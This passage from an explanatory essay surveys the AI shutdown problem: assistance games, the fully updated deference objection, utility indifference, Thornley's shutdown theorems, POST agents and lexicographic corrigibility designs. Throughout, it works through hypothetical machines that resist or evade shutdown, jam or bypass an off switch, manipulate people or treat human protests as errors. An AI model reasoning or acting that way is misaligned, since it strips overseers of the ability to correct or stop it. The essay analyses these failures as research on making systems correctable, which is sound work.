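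If Robbie gives the hint its proper weight, it proposes the hotel Harriet hinted at, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Booking without her would be worth 54 − 0.1 × 40 = 50, so Δ is 4. If the designer has taught Robbie that hints are worthless, it picks one of the ten hotels at random, and deferring is worth only 0.1 × 60 = 6. Without her, this Robbie would book nothing, so Δ is 6. Its incentive to defer is 50% larger, but it is nearly useless, because Harriet can veto a bad hotel but her veto doesn't tell Robbie which one she wanted. Ignoring the hint reduces her average gain by 48 with ten hotels to choose from, and would reduce it by 24 with two.

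Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They expect this conflict to get worse as machines take on more complex decisions. It also gives a company a commercial reason to avoid making its machines underconfident, since customers will notice a useless assistant every day but may never notice that a confident one would have resisted being switched off.

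*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the same two conditions when it reviews the result a decade later. The machine's uncertainty must be calibrated to the evidence, and the machine must regard human interventions as sufficiently rational signals. The machine has less reason to defer if either condition is weakened.

A third condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper, is that Harriet's decision is the only evidence Robbie can get. If there were other evidence, they write, Robbie might have an incentive to disable the switch, collect the evidence, and then decide for itself. In the example of the fallible Harriet, when Robbie's best guess is 10 and her typical error is 40, booking at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 12.8. If Robbie could learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her from her old travel diaries, reading them first and deciding alone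 would be worth 17.6, which is 4.8 more than deferring.

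## The objection that deference ends as the machine learns

In the last example, Robbie did best by reading Harriet's travel diaries and then deciding about the hotel alone. It learned everything from the diaries that it would have learned from her decision, and more. A capable machine could also watch her, question her and read her letters until it had nothing left to learn from her decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that such a machine would then resist being switched off much as a paperclip maximiser would. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

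### A hotel that Robbie is sure about

Robbie once thought the hotel might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Harriet. Suppose it has since narrowed the range to between 5 and 25, with every value still equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 15 on average. If Harriet never makes a mistake, she will approve the booking, so deferring is also worth 15 and Robbie gains nothing by it. If she gives the wrong answer once in 50 times, deferring loses one good booking in 50 and prevents no bad ones, because Robbie is already sure the hotel is worth at least 5 to her.

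| Values Robbie thinks possible | Booking at once | Deferring, if Harriet never errs | Deferring, if she errs once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.48 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 | 15 | 14.7 |

Harriet is as reliable in the second row as in the first, and only Robbie's knowledge has changed. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports a similar pattern in games with several players, where the less uncertain the machine is, the closer to perfectly rational the human must be before the machine will ask her.

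If the hotel really is worth between 5 and 25, none of this harms Harriet. But MIRI is worried about a Robbie whose model of her preferences leaves something out. Suppose the hotel is above a nightclub, Harriet can't sleep through noise, and Robbie's model doesn't include noise. The booking's true value is −30. When she reaches for the switch, Robbie has already ruled out every value below 5, so it assumes that this is the one time in 50 when she gets it wrong.

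### Paperclips in humanity's favourite colour

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's centre at Berkeley.) He imagines a partly successful machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its horrified makers try to shut it down. They argue that if it kills them, it will never be sure of the colour, whereas if they survive, they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right colour. The machine asks for their favourite colour. They tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

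Alexander also gives a more fully reasoned version. A machine has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the switch, so it drops that theory. Suppose that the right product is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7 (the figures are invented).

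| What the machine does next | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips, or makes yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 0.7 |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is true, then acts on it | Nearly 1 |

Without the last row, the machine would accept being switched off. The case for accepting would look even stronger with a million theories left, because a guess would be worth almost nothing and people would easily do better. But staying on to learn is worth nearly 1 however many theories there are, as long as little value is lost in learning.

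The full argument has six premises.

1. Robbie defers because Harriet's decision carries information about what she wants.
2. Robbie can expect this only if it believes that her behaviour reflects what she wants. In that case it can also learn by watching and questioning her, without giving her control.
3. Learning first and then acting is worth more than being switched off, because Robbie can pursue what Harriet wants more effectively than she can.
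4. Once nothing more is worth learning, Robbie's remaining doubts average out, and it acts as if it had a fixed objective.
5. A capable Robbie foresees this, so it has a reason to keep itself running now.
6. The objective it ends up with will be badly wrong, because its designers had to write the rule by which it turns behaviour into preferences, and nobody knows the right rule.

If all six premises are true, the off switch fails in the situation where people need it most. The first five imply only that Robbie will stop deferring. Without the sixth, that would be no worse than a good doctor no longer asking her patients to check her arithmetic.

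The second and fourth premises are hard to avoid. A designer could try to make Robbie believe that Harriet's behaviour reveals little about her preferences, but then her reaching for the switch would also reveal little, and Robbie would have no reason to defer. The designer could instead give Robbie a doubt that no evidence can settle, but Robbie would then act on the average of the possibilities from the start, as the robot that couldn't ask about the river did.

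*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) illustrates the fifth premise with a small game. It extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives Robbie two possible actions. One is worth −1 to Harriet each time and the other is worth 1, but Robbie doesn't know this. Robbie proposes the bad action first, and Harriet tells it to shut down. In a game of one round it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for the rest of the round, stay on, and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave's simple fix is to let Harriet answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". If she chooses "shut down" when she could have said "wait", Robbie can infer that it has nothing worth proposing.

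Russell made a related argument in reply to Alexander, that staying on to observe is itself an action. Robbie might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, so unless it is certain that observing does no harm, it should ask permission for that too. And if observing is "absolutely guaranteed to be harmless," Russell asked, "what's the issue?" His reply doesn't address what Robbie does after it has finished observing, which is what the makers of the coloured paperclips had reason to fear.

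MIRI still holds this view. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a machine that learns preferences might go wrong. It might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also work out where its learning will end up, skip to that result, and "ignore the frantically waving humans" who say that the learning has gone wrong. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the passage on this last failure.

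### How obedience changes as a robot learns

Russell and his colleagues had studied the decline of obedience five years before Alexander's post, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). In the paper's model, Harriet gives Robbie a series of orders, each naming one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and Harriet's preferences are a set of weights, one for each feature, that only she knows. An action's value to her, V, is the weighted sum of its features. She orders an action with probability proportional to exp(V/2), so she usually picks a good one and seldom makes a serious mistake. Robbie estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not she ordered it.

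Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the average of its posterior does at least as well on every round as one that always obeys, and that the two do equally well only if Harriet is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the learning robot earned more than the obedient one and obeyed less and less. In the long run, it obeys only when the order is the best one available. So if Harriet orders the best action 70 per cent of the time, Robbie will eventually obey her about 70 per cent of the time. The more mistakes Harriet makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that learns, although Robbie takes longer to learn from her.

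On this view, MIRI is right that Robbie stops deferring as it learns, but this is not a problem, because Robbie stops when it knows better and Harriet is better off as a result.

Then Milli and colleagues gave Robbie the wrong list of features. When they added irrelevant ones, Robbie was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still learned to do as well as possible. When they left out features that Harriet cared about, Robbie was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

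The lopsided result makes sense because an irrelevant feature gives Robbie one more possible reason for an order that looks strange, and later orders will show that this reason was wrong. If a feature is missing, Robbie's model doesn't contain Harriet's reason for the order, so Robbie can only conclude that she made a mistake.

### Why a prior that excludes the truth is worse than a vague one

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Harriet minds about the river, and every night she orders Robbie to stop the line. One version of Robbie starts with a 1 per cent probability that she minds. The other has a model in which nobody minds about rivers, so its probability is zero. Both start with a 90 per cent probability that she is careful, meaning that she gives the wrong order one night in ten, and a 10 per cent probability that she gives orders at random. Bayes' rule then produces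 these probabilities.

| Orders to stop so far | First Robbie: she minds | First Robbie: her orders are random | Second Robbie: her orders are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% | 93% |
| 5 | 63% | 37% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | over 99.99% |

The first Robbie begins by suspecting Harriet's judgement but ends up understanding her. The second has no other way to explain her orders, so each one makes it surer that she is unreliable. After ten nights, it treats her reaching for the off switch as a malfunction. More evidence has made it worse, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. Adam Gleave gives a more everyday example in the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. A machine convinced that you love vanilla ice cream hears you ask for chocolate and concludes that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

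Milli and colleagues proposed a test that a robot could use to detect that its model is missing something. Suppose Robbie's model contains only things that increase with the speed of the line. The fastest speed is then best if Harriet likes these things on balance, and the slowest is best if she doesn't. No way of weighting them makes a middling speed best, so if she orders one, she has either made a mistake or has a reason that Robbie's model leaves out. Robbie therefore obeys her first ten orders, even when it the model implies a different speed would be better, and counts how many of them the model can explain when each is taken separately. If it can't explain enough of them, Robbie stops relying on its own judgement and keeps obeying. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

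The test requires Robbie to learn by choosing the weights that best fit Harriet's orders, with no prior favouring other weights. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot that learns this way is at least as obedient to her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. It also takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes she has, unlike the theoretically optimal robot. They recommended that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them lean towards obedience for now.

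### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to make a machine defer. His example is a game in which a robot, Robbie, is uncertain about the preferences of a human, Harriet, and still ignores her.

Robbie can do a safe job worth 1 to Harriet or take a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, depending on preferences only she knows. One machine in ten has a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus, that makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty Robbie still doesn't know Harriet's preferences, but it believes the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe job, so nothing she says about her preferences can change its choice.

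In half of the faulty cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, the gamble loses 50. The other 95 per cent can earn at most 2 each, so Harriet's average is at best 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, and she would do better without Robbie.

Adding an off switch halfway through the gamble doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty Robbie estimates that carrying on is worth at least 2, so it carries on. If the programmers wire Robbie to shut down whenever she orders it to, she can tell it to do the safe job and switch it off if it gambles anyway. There is a 90% chance that it does the safe job, worth 1, and a 10% chance that she has to switch it off, worth 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty Robbie can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the average falls below zero again.

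Robbie was uncertain about Harriet's preferences but not about the formula that assigned values to them, so its uncertainty didn't protect her. Carey points out that the theorems about deference assume that the machine's posterior is correct, and a wrong prior or formula breaks that assumption.

He also found that a flawed robot could pass the test for missing features. Suppose Robbie's software records both "pause the line" and "shut down" as "stop", and carries out every "stop" as a pause. Harriet orders it to shut down ten times. Robbie correctly predicts "stop" each time, so it passes the test. From then on it relies on its own model and may never shut down.

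Gleave replies that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and the other inventors of assistance games never claimed that the method would work under Carey's assumptions. His reply is a fair defence of assistance games as a way of making useful machines, but a weaker defence of the off switch. People want the switch for when something else has gone wrong, and a programming error is one of the likelier failures.

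### How nearly right the machine would have to be

Russell's simplest answer is that a machine which has learned correctly does no harm by acting on what it knows. Carey and Tom Everitt later proved something similar in *Human Control* (2023). A machine in an assistance game always shuts down when an attentive human would ask it to, provided that it knows her values for certain, knows what she has observed and controls its own shutdown, and that she never asks unnecessarily. Complete knowledge of her values removed the reason for a shutdown in the off-switch game, but here it helps to guarantee one, because Harriet never makes the unnecessary requests that gave a knowledgeable Robbie its reason to bypass her.

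No machine will learn anybody's values perfectly, but Russell doesn't think it needs to. He told Astral Codex Ten that if a machine's utility function were 0.1 per cent off, so that people got at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, the result would probably still be "way better than their own unaided efforts".

By his definition of 0.1 per cent, that must be right. But a small error in the utility function can produce a large error in the result. Take the Harriet who splits 100 units between paperclips and everything else, with utility ln p + ln q. If Robbie underestimates the weight on everything else by 0.1 per cent, it divides the units 50.025 to 49.975, and she loses less than a millionth of a unit of utility. But if she cares about a thousand things and Robbie's objective includes 999 of them, that objective is also 99.9 per cent complete, and Robbie will drive the missing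 one as low as it can go. Russell's answer works when the weights are wrong, but when terms are missing, it needs a machine that never quite rules out that something outside its objective matters.

Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. He gave no proof of this, and the exchange didn't settle it. Alexander had objected that having a machine learn preferences only moves the problem up a level, since somebody must still get the learning rule right. Russell compared this to asking someone for the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress, even though it doesn't yet give the number.

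Yudkowsky agreed that the approach brings people closer to a machine so good that nobody would want to stop it, because a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he denied that it brings them any closer to a machine they can stop. If the designers left out one line of the rule, he argued, the finished machine wouldn't let them add it later.

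### What Harriet knows and Robbie does not

Even if Robbie knows Harriet's tastes completely, it may still lack facts about her situation, like the building work next door to the hotel, so it has a reason to keep listening. But Robbie may also know things Harriet doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, analyses what happens when each side can see things the other can't.

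Robbie can always defer to Harriet without loss in the extreme case where she sees everything it sees. In the opposite case, where it sees everything she sees, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even when neither of them knows the whole truth.

In between, Robbie may bypass a perfectly rational Harriet. In their example, she wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only Robbie knows which one of the two its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

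| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Harriet has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If Robbie always asks, Harriet can't tell which code it has. If she has the old system, she expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses. If she has the new one, she expects 2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. Robbie does better to run the old-system code without asking and to ask only when it has the new-system code. Harriet then knows which code she is approving, and the overall average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

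If Robbie could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the code that works, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. So Robbie bypasses her here because it can't give her this information. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited amount of extra communication can make the machine defer less, as can giving the human more information or the machine less.

This reply to MIRI therefore gets weaker as machines improve. A machine with more sensors and faster reasoning than Harriet comes closer to never needing to defer to her, and its plans may become too complicated to explain to her. It can also ask her for the facts it lacks. Once she has told Robbie about the building work, she loses the advantage that knowing about it gave her.

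### Whether the learning ever ends

Russell's most direct reply was that the objection "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". He said a machine could become certain that people want coloured paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He proposes to start from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and let it converge gradually. Until then, the machine acts cautiously and asks permission. Yudkowsky answered that the machine needn't become certain, because it stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the trouble of collecting, and then acts on its average guess.

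The worse a plan could turn out, the less doubt Robbie needs in order to keep deferring. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that a plan is worth 15 to Harriet, and she still errs once in 50 times. If the remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance of a bad hotel worth −40, acting at once has an expected value of 14.95 and deferring 14.68, so Robbie acts. If it is the chance of a disaster worth −10,000, acting has an expected value of 4.99 and deferring 14.49, so Robbie defers. This works only if Robbie's prior includes the disaster.

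The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) takes this further in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that pessimists look at what a machine prefers before anyone has objected. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives a machine new evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic. When Harriet tells Robbie, the machine in the last example, to stop, it raises its estimate of the probability of disaster from 0.1 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Carrying on is now worth about −450, so it shuts down. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a machine to carry on regardless must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. He thinks this assumption needs its own defence and goes far beyond the claim that machines won't always do what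 people want.

Russell is right that the objection works only if Robbie's prior excludes the truth or Robbie badly misreads Harriet's behaviour. Otherwise, Robbie can't finish learning and still be planning something that she would rightly stop, because it would have predicted her protest, counted it as evidence and dropped the plan. If the protest surprises Robbie, it still had something to learn. Robbie will carry on only if it can explain the protest away, as in the case where it decided her orders were random. Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes that Russell is right unless the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky is right.

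The dispute is therefore about whether designers can build a machine that leaves enough possibilities open. A broad prior over preferences isn't enough, because Robbie also needs a correct model of how Harriet's actions relate to what she wants. If Robbie takes shouting for enthusiasm, no prior will correct the mistake. In a comment under Freedman and Gleave's post, one of the two suggests keeping the machine uncertain about how people behave as well as about what they want, since nobody will ever have a fully accurate model of a human being. Another commenter lists the standard statistical remedies, which include models that can grow more complex as data arrive and updating rules designed for cases where every available model is wrong.

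Keeping the doubt explicit has some formal support. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had Robbie learn Harriet's utility function from her stated choices. They proved that when she is imperfectly rational, Robbie stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that function, rather than making a single best prediction of what she wants. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since Carey's faulty robot was uncertain too.

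A machine might also doubt its own competence. *The Veto Variable* applies its argument for resisting oversight only to machines that treat both their goal and their competence as settled. A Robbie that knew exactly what Harriet wanted could still value the switch as protection against its own mistakes. In Carey's game, suppose the faulty Robbie knew that one machine in ten has the sign wrong, and that Harriet orders a needless shutdown only once in 200 times. It would value the gamble at about 23 before she speaks and about −43 after she orders it to shut down, so it would obey.

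That version of Robbie survives because someone anticipated sign errors. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Because no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values, he argues, designers will have to take shortcuts, each of which may contain a mistake. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that still works when the machine's prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong.

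## The alternative of building in acceptance of shutdown directly

Carey's shutdown module reflects a different approach from Russell's. Designers following it make a machine accept shutdown whatever it believes about human preferences. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would require. A corrigible machine, in this paper's sense, at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs a broken off switch or at least reports the fault, and any new machine it builds is corrigible too.

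Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered uncertainty about the goal and rejected it a year before the first paper on assistance games. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. But the machine would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. This is an early version of the problem of fully updated deference.

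They also rejected penalties for deceiving people or blocking the switch, because a machine whose goal still favours deception would look for kinds that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster design that burns the bread.

### Compensating a machine for being switched off

To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues reduced it to a shutdown button. The machine must shut down when somebody presses the button, and must neither prevent anyone from pressing it nor cause them to. It may build other machines only if they obey the button too. Within these limits, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

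Suppose Robbie's ordinary goal is to make boxes of paperclips. It expects to make 100 today, but there is an even chance that Harriet will press the shutdown button first. If shutting down is worth 0 to Robbie, leaving the button alone is worth 50. Jamming the button means making one fewer box but is worth 99, so Robbie jams it. If shutting down is worth 200, Robbie does better to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming enough to make Harriet press it.

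In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend a machine of this second kind, whose goal is to be shut down. They argue that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. They think the risk that it would manipulate people into pressing the button is not so serious.

Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until Robbie finds cheaper wire and expects to make 300. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference that adjusts the figure automatically. When Harriet presses the button, Robbie receives the utility it would have expected if she had not. For an action a, the adjustment is

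f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a],

where U_N is Robbie's ordinary utility function and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. With this adjustment, a has the same expected value whether or not Harriet presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 100 and jamming it is worth 99, so Robbie leaves it alone.

Soares and colleagues prove that this Robbie shuts down when Harriet presses the button and never gives up anything to change the chance that she will. Until she presses it, Robbie behaves exactly like a machine that believes she never will, so it loses no usefulness. But the method fails for the same reason. Suppose Robbie writes the software for ten forklifts, and making them respond to the button would mean one fewer box. Robbie would treat this as a waste because it acts as if nobody will press the button, however dangerous a forklift that ignores it would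 be.

The method can also make Robbie press its own button. Suppose a coin toss gives Robbie 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If Robbie builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for shutdown is 10. Robbie then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, which makes building the arm worth 10.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open". They added that even "shut down" is hard to define. A machine halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, but making the site safe first could take days.

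### Why the difficulty is general

The trouble goes beyond one formula. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about machines that meet some ordinary-looking conditions.

According to his first theorem, a machine that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem applies to machines that, among other conditions, think at least one step ahead, prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, and do not object to tampering with the button as such.

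The second theorem shows that useful machines will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in a life that can be short or long. For lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Preferences are complete if they either rank one of any two options higher or treat the two as exactly equal. If the machine's preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of the pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to prevent shutdown or to bring it about.

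According to the third theorem, the more patient a machine is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. For example, a machine that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tonight. But a machine with no patience is of little use.

A designer who wants Robbie to leave the button alone must therefore break at least one of the conditions. One obvious way is to train Robbie to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this gives much assurance, because a machine trained not to block the button may have learned only not to block it. It might still hide its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button. The dislike might also be outweighed by the chance of a much larger gain than any Robbie met in training.

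The theorems don't refute Russell's proposal. As Thorstad points out, a machine in an assistance game can meet the tampering condition and still shut down, because it treats Harriet's request as evidence against carrying on. But if Robbie has decided that her orders are random, her request no longer gives it that evidence.

### A machine with no preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes building machines whose preferences violate the completeness condition. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is roughly a machine's whole life up to shutdown. Robbie would prefer a one-day life with more paperclips to a one-day life with fewer, but would have no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life, which in practice means he would choose between them at random.

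This differs from treating the two lives as equal, because the machine would still have no preference between them if one had extra paperclips. Thornley compares the machine to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

In his main example, the machine cares only about paperclips and people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is more likely to run for longer.

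| Robbie's choice | If shut down early | If shut down later | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. A POST paperclip maximiser compares the results for each length of life separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it lets people switch it off. It doesn't choose at random here, because both options leave some chance of both lengths. Thornley proves that a POST machine never gives anything up merely to make one length of life more likely than another, if it also won't give anything up to influence a choice between things it has no preference between. He expects any competent agent to meet that condition.

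The guarantee holds only where resisting shutdown has a drawback and brings no other advantage for a life of a given length. It could fail, for example, if Robbie built a factory on top of its only off switch because that was the best site. Thornley's remedy is to have several switches. Robbie might also reason that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful, and so could expect to make many more paperclips. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power, so Robbie would barely try to resist. In his example, this resistance raises its chance of a longer life from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent.

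Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the machine can still invest for the future. Suppose Robbie can earn Harriet $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Robbie adds what it would earn if shut down tonight to what it would earn if still running tomorrow, without weighting either by its probability. Taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. This is sensible if the chance of shutdown tonight is 1 per cent. But Robbie also invests if the chance is 99 per cent, when investing earns 3 cents on average and taking the dollar earns $1. Designers can give the two cases different weights, but they have to choose the weights during training.

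Thorstad objects that a machine can often do more good if it runs longer. In his example, a machine can press a button to run for five steps instead of two, which lets it collect more coins. A machine trained to be neutral presses the button only half the time, however many more coins it could collect. He calls this loss a safety tax and thinks it is worth accepting only if shutdown resistance is as serious a danger as those who warn of it believe.

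There is some evidence that training can produce this neutrality. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's reward each time it chose the same length again. They trained two small language models this way, then tested them on 500 multiple-choice problems of a kind not used in training. In one problem, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. It can accept a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown, scoring 4 if it is shut down early and 9 if it is not. Or it can spend effort to halve that chance, which lowers the scores to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral model should decline to do so.

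Training reduced the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. In both models, it also reduced the share of problems on which interfering was the most likely choice from more than half to almost none. But the trained models were still a long way from never interfering. The problems also stated every probability and offered no chance to deceive anyone.

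### Putting shutdown above every task

Another approach gives the machine complete preferences but ranks obedience above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this requires giving up the assumption, built into ordinary utility functions, that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of any other. They use lexicographic utilities, under which the machine first compares its options by whether they comply with a shutdown order and considers its task only to break ties.

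Putting a large weight on obedience may look like giving it strict priority. Suppose obeying a shutdown order is worth a million boxes to one Robbie, while another puts obedience before any number of boxes. In the first two rows of the table, Harriet has ordered Robbie to shut down. In the last two she has not, and Robbie can either work or spend the day testing its switch.

| Robbie's choice | Chance that it obeys an order | Boxes | Score with a weight of a million |
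|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Carry on | 0 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Work all day | 0.9999990 | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| Test the switch all day | 0.9999995 | 0 | 999,999.5 |

The weighted Robbie disobeys because it values five million boxes more than obedience. The strict Robbie shuts down however many boxes are at stake. But when there is no order, the weighted Robbie gets on with its work, while the strict one tests its switch all day to gain one chance in two million. Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would keep checking it in this way. A strict rule therefore has to apply to something Robbie can fully comply with, such as an order it has received, rather than a probability it can always improve a little.

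Benavoli and colleagues apply their rule to Harriet's instruction. If she says "shut down", being off ranks above everything else, and if she says "don't shut down", staying on does. Robbie therefore has no fixed preference for being on or off, which avoids the conflict in Thornley's theorems. They show that the design meets the requirements in theory. It assumes that Robbie recognises the instruction and knows what would count as evading it, which they acknowledge is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. The design also makes Robbie less useful when Harriet orders a shutdown by mistake, because it must stop working however valuable the work is.

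Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch as it is, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

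The weights work like strict priority because he assumes that the task can never be worth more than some limit B. If Robbie's factory could never make more than 1,000 boxes, a weight of 1,001 on obedience would be enough. The guarantee would not hold for a paperclip maximiser whose task score had no limit.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, this machine always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, however often the human makes mistakes and whatever the human and the machine can each see. In the example of Harriet's files, the machine would always ask. If it couldn't tell her which code it had, she would lose the 0.75 that Robbie gained for her by sometimes acting alone. She also has to approve every action, including routine ones. The second utility function penalises any change to the switch, so it would discourage the machine from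 repairing a broken one.

In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate each of the five values. Nayebi shows that in a single round the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in these estimates and in the machine's planning. He extends the result to many rounds, provided that every machine the original one creates inherits the same five values. But that theorem's conditions are very restrictive. One safety margin, which is smaller than α₄, must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. Since α₄ is the smallest of those four, M is more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be below 1/9. Each step then counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, so the machine would hardly plan ahead. Thornley describes a similar conflict between patience and accepting shutdown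 in his third theorem.

### What accepting shutdown leaves undone

Russell's side has a good answer to all these designs: a machine can accept shutdown and still do harm until somebody shuts it down. Thornley's example is a paperclip maximiser with an off switch. If it manages Harriet's 100 units of resource, it will go past the even split and continue until she stops it. A Robbie trying to satisfy her preferences would have a reason to stop by itself.

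Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible and still leave people worse off, or benefit them while resisting correction. His proof that his own design is beneficial in a single round assumes that the human always stops an action when her evidence implies that it would be worse than shutdown. This is a strong assumption. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have halted production at any time, but he didn't know that he needed to. Shutdown also can't undo harm already done, such as acid released into a river.

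The two approaches address different failures, so designers can combine them. Benavoli and colleagues do this by giving the shutdown order priority over the task of helping a human whose preferences the machine is still learning. Robbie's uncertainty would then guide its ordinary work, and the order would still stop it even if its model of Harriet were wrong. Thornley describes his proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make machines that do what people want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. His machines can have almost any preferences between lives of the same length, including a preference for doing what the user wants.

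A combined design would still need to specify whose orders count and when. Giving strict priority to any passenger's order would let the toddler in the self-driving car shut it down. Thorstad therefore limits the requirement to accept shutdown to particular circumstances, and the ones that matter for his purposes are those where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe.

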